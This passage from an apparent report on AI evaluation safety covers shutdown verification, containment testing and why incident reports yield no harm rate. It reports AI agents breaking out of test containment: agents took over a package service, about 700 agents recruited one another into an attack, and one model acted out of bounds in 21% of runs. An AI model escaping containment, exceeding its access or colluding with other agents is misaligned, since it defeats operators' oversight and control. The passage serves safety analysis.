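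The verifier runs after the stop and therefore never delays it. Its result covers only what it checks, so if it looks only for recorded programs, it will miss any that were never recorded. It should also compare what is running on each machine with what should be running there. When the record is incomplete, the operators may also have to stop unrelated work.

Short-lived login credentials make an imperfect shutdown less serious. If an agent's credentials expire after an hour, a program that the controller missed will soon lose access. The Australian guidance recommends short-lived credentials and tells organisations to test their emergency shutdown procedures.

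NIST, NSA and CISA advise testers to verify and strengthen containment before agents resume work. OpenAI discovered the takeover of its package service on 5 July and resumed testing on 7 July. Agents were on the internet the next day. A supervised escape attempt against the rebuilt service might have revealed the new flaw before the agents found it.

### Why these cases give no rate

A single accident proves that a test can go wrong in a particular way, but it does not show how often, because inquiries rarely count the tests that went well. Nobody knows how many candle checks at Browns Ferry ended without a fire. These case reports therefore do not provide r, the probability that one test does harm, which is needed for the earlier formula for the best test interval.

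AISI comes closest to giving a rate, because it reported every run. Mythos 5 acted out of bounds in 21% of its runs, with a 95% confidence interval of about 10% to 36% if the runs were independent. This rate comes from one hacking challenge with open internet access and some faulty prompts, so it is weak evidence about sealed tests and even weaker evidence about ordinary use.

Anthropic's first review found six harmful runs among the 141,006 in which Claude could have obtained internet access, or about one in 23,500. That rate is easy to misread, because the relevant comparison is with runs that actually had an open connection. If there were only 600 of those (an invented figure), the rate would be 1%. The review also missed the fourth incident.

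At OpenAI, about 700 agents out of tens of thousands took part in the attack, or a few per cent at most. Because the agents recruited one another, they count as something closer to one event than to 700 when estimating how often such an evaluation leads to an attack. The number of attackers might have been anywhere from zero to thousands, depending on whether the agents had a message board and how early they had it.

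The published cases also include only incidents that organisations found. Anthropic found its own only because it searched old records after OpenAI's disclosure. The number of reports could therefore rise because more organisations are searching, even if the danger has not increased.

Reports of near-misses would help. NIST, NSA and CISA define a near-miss as an event that did not become an incident but created a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. Near-misses are more common than disasters, so they produce usable statistics sooner. To calculate a rate, outsiders would also need to know how many runs each model had, how many of those runs had an open connection, and how thoroughly the testers had searched the records.
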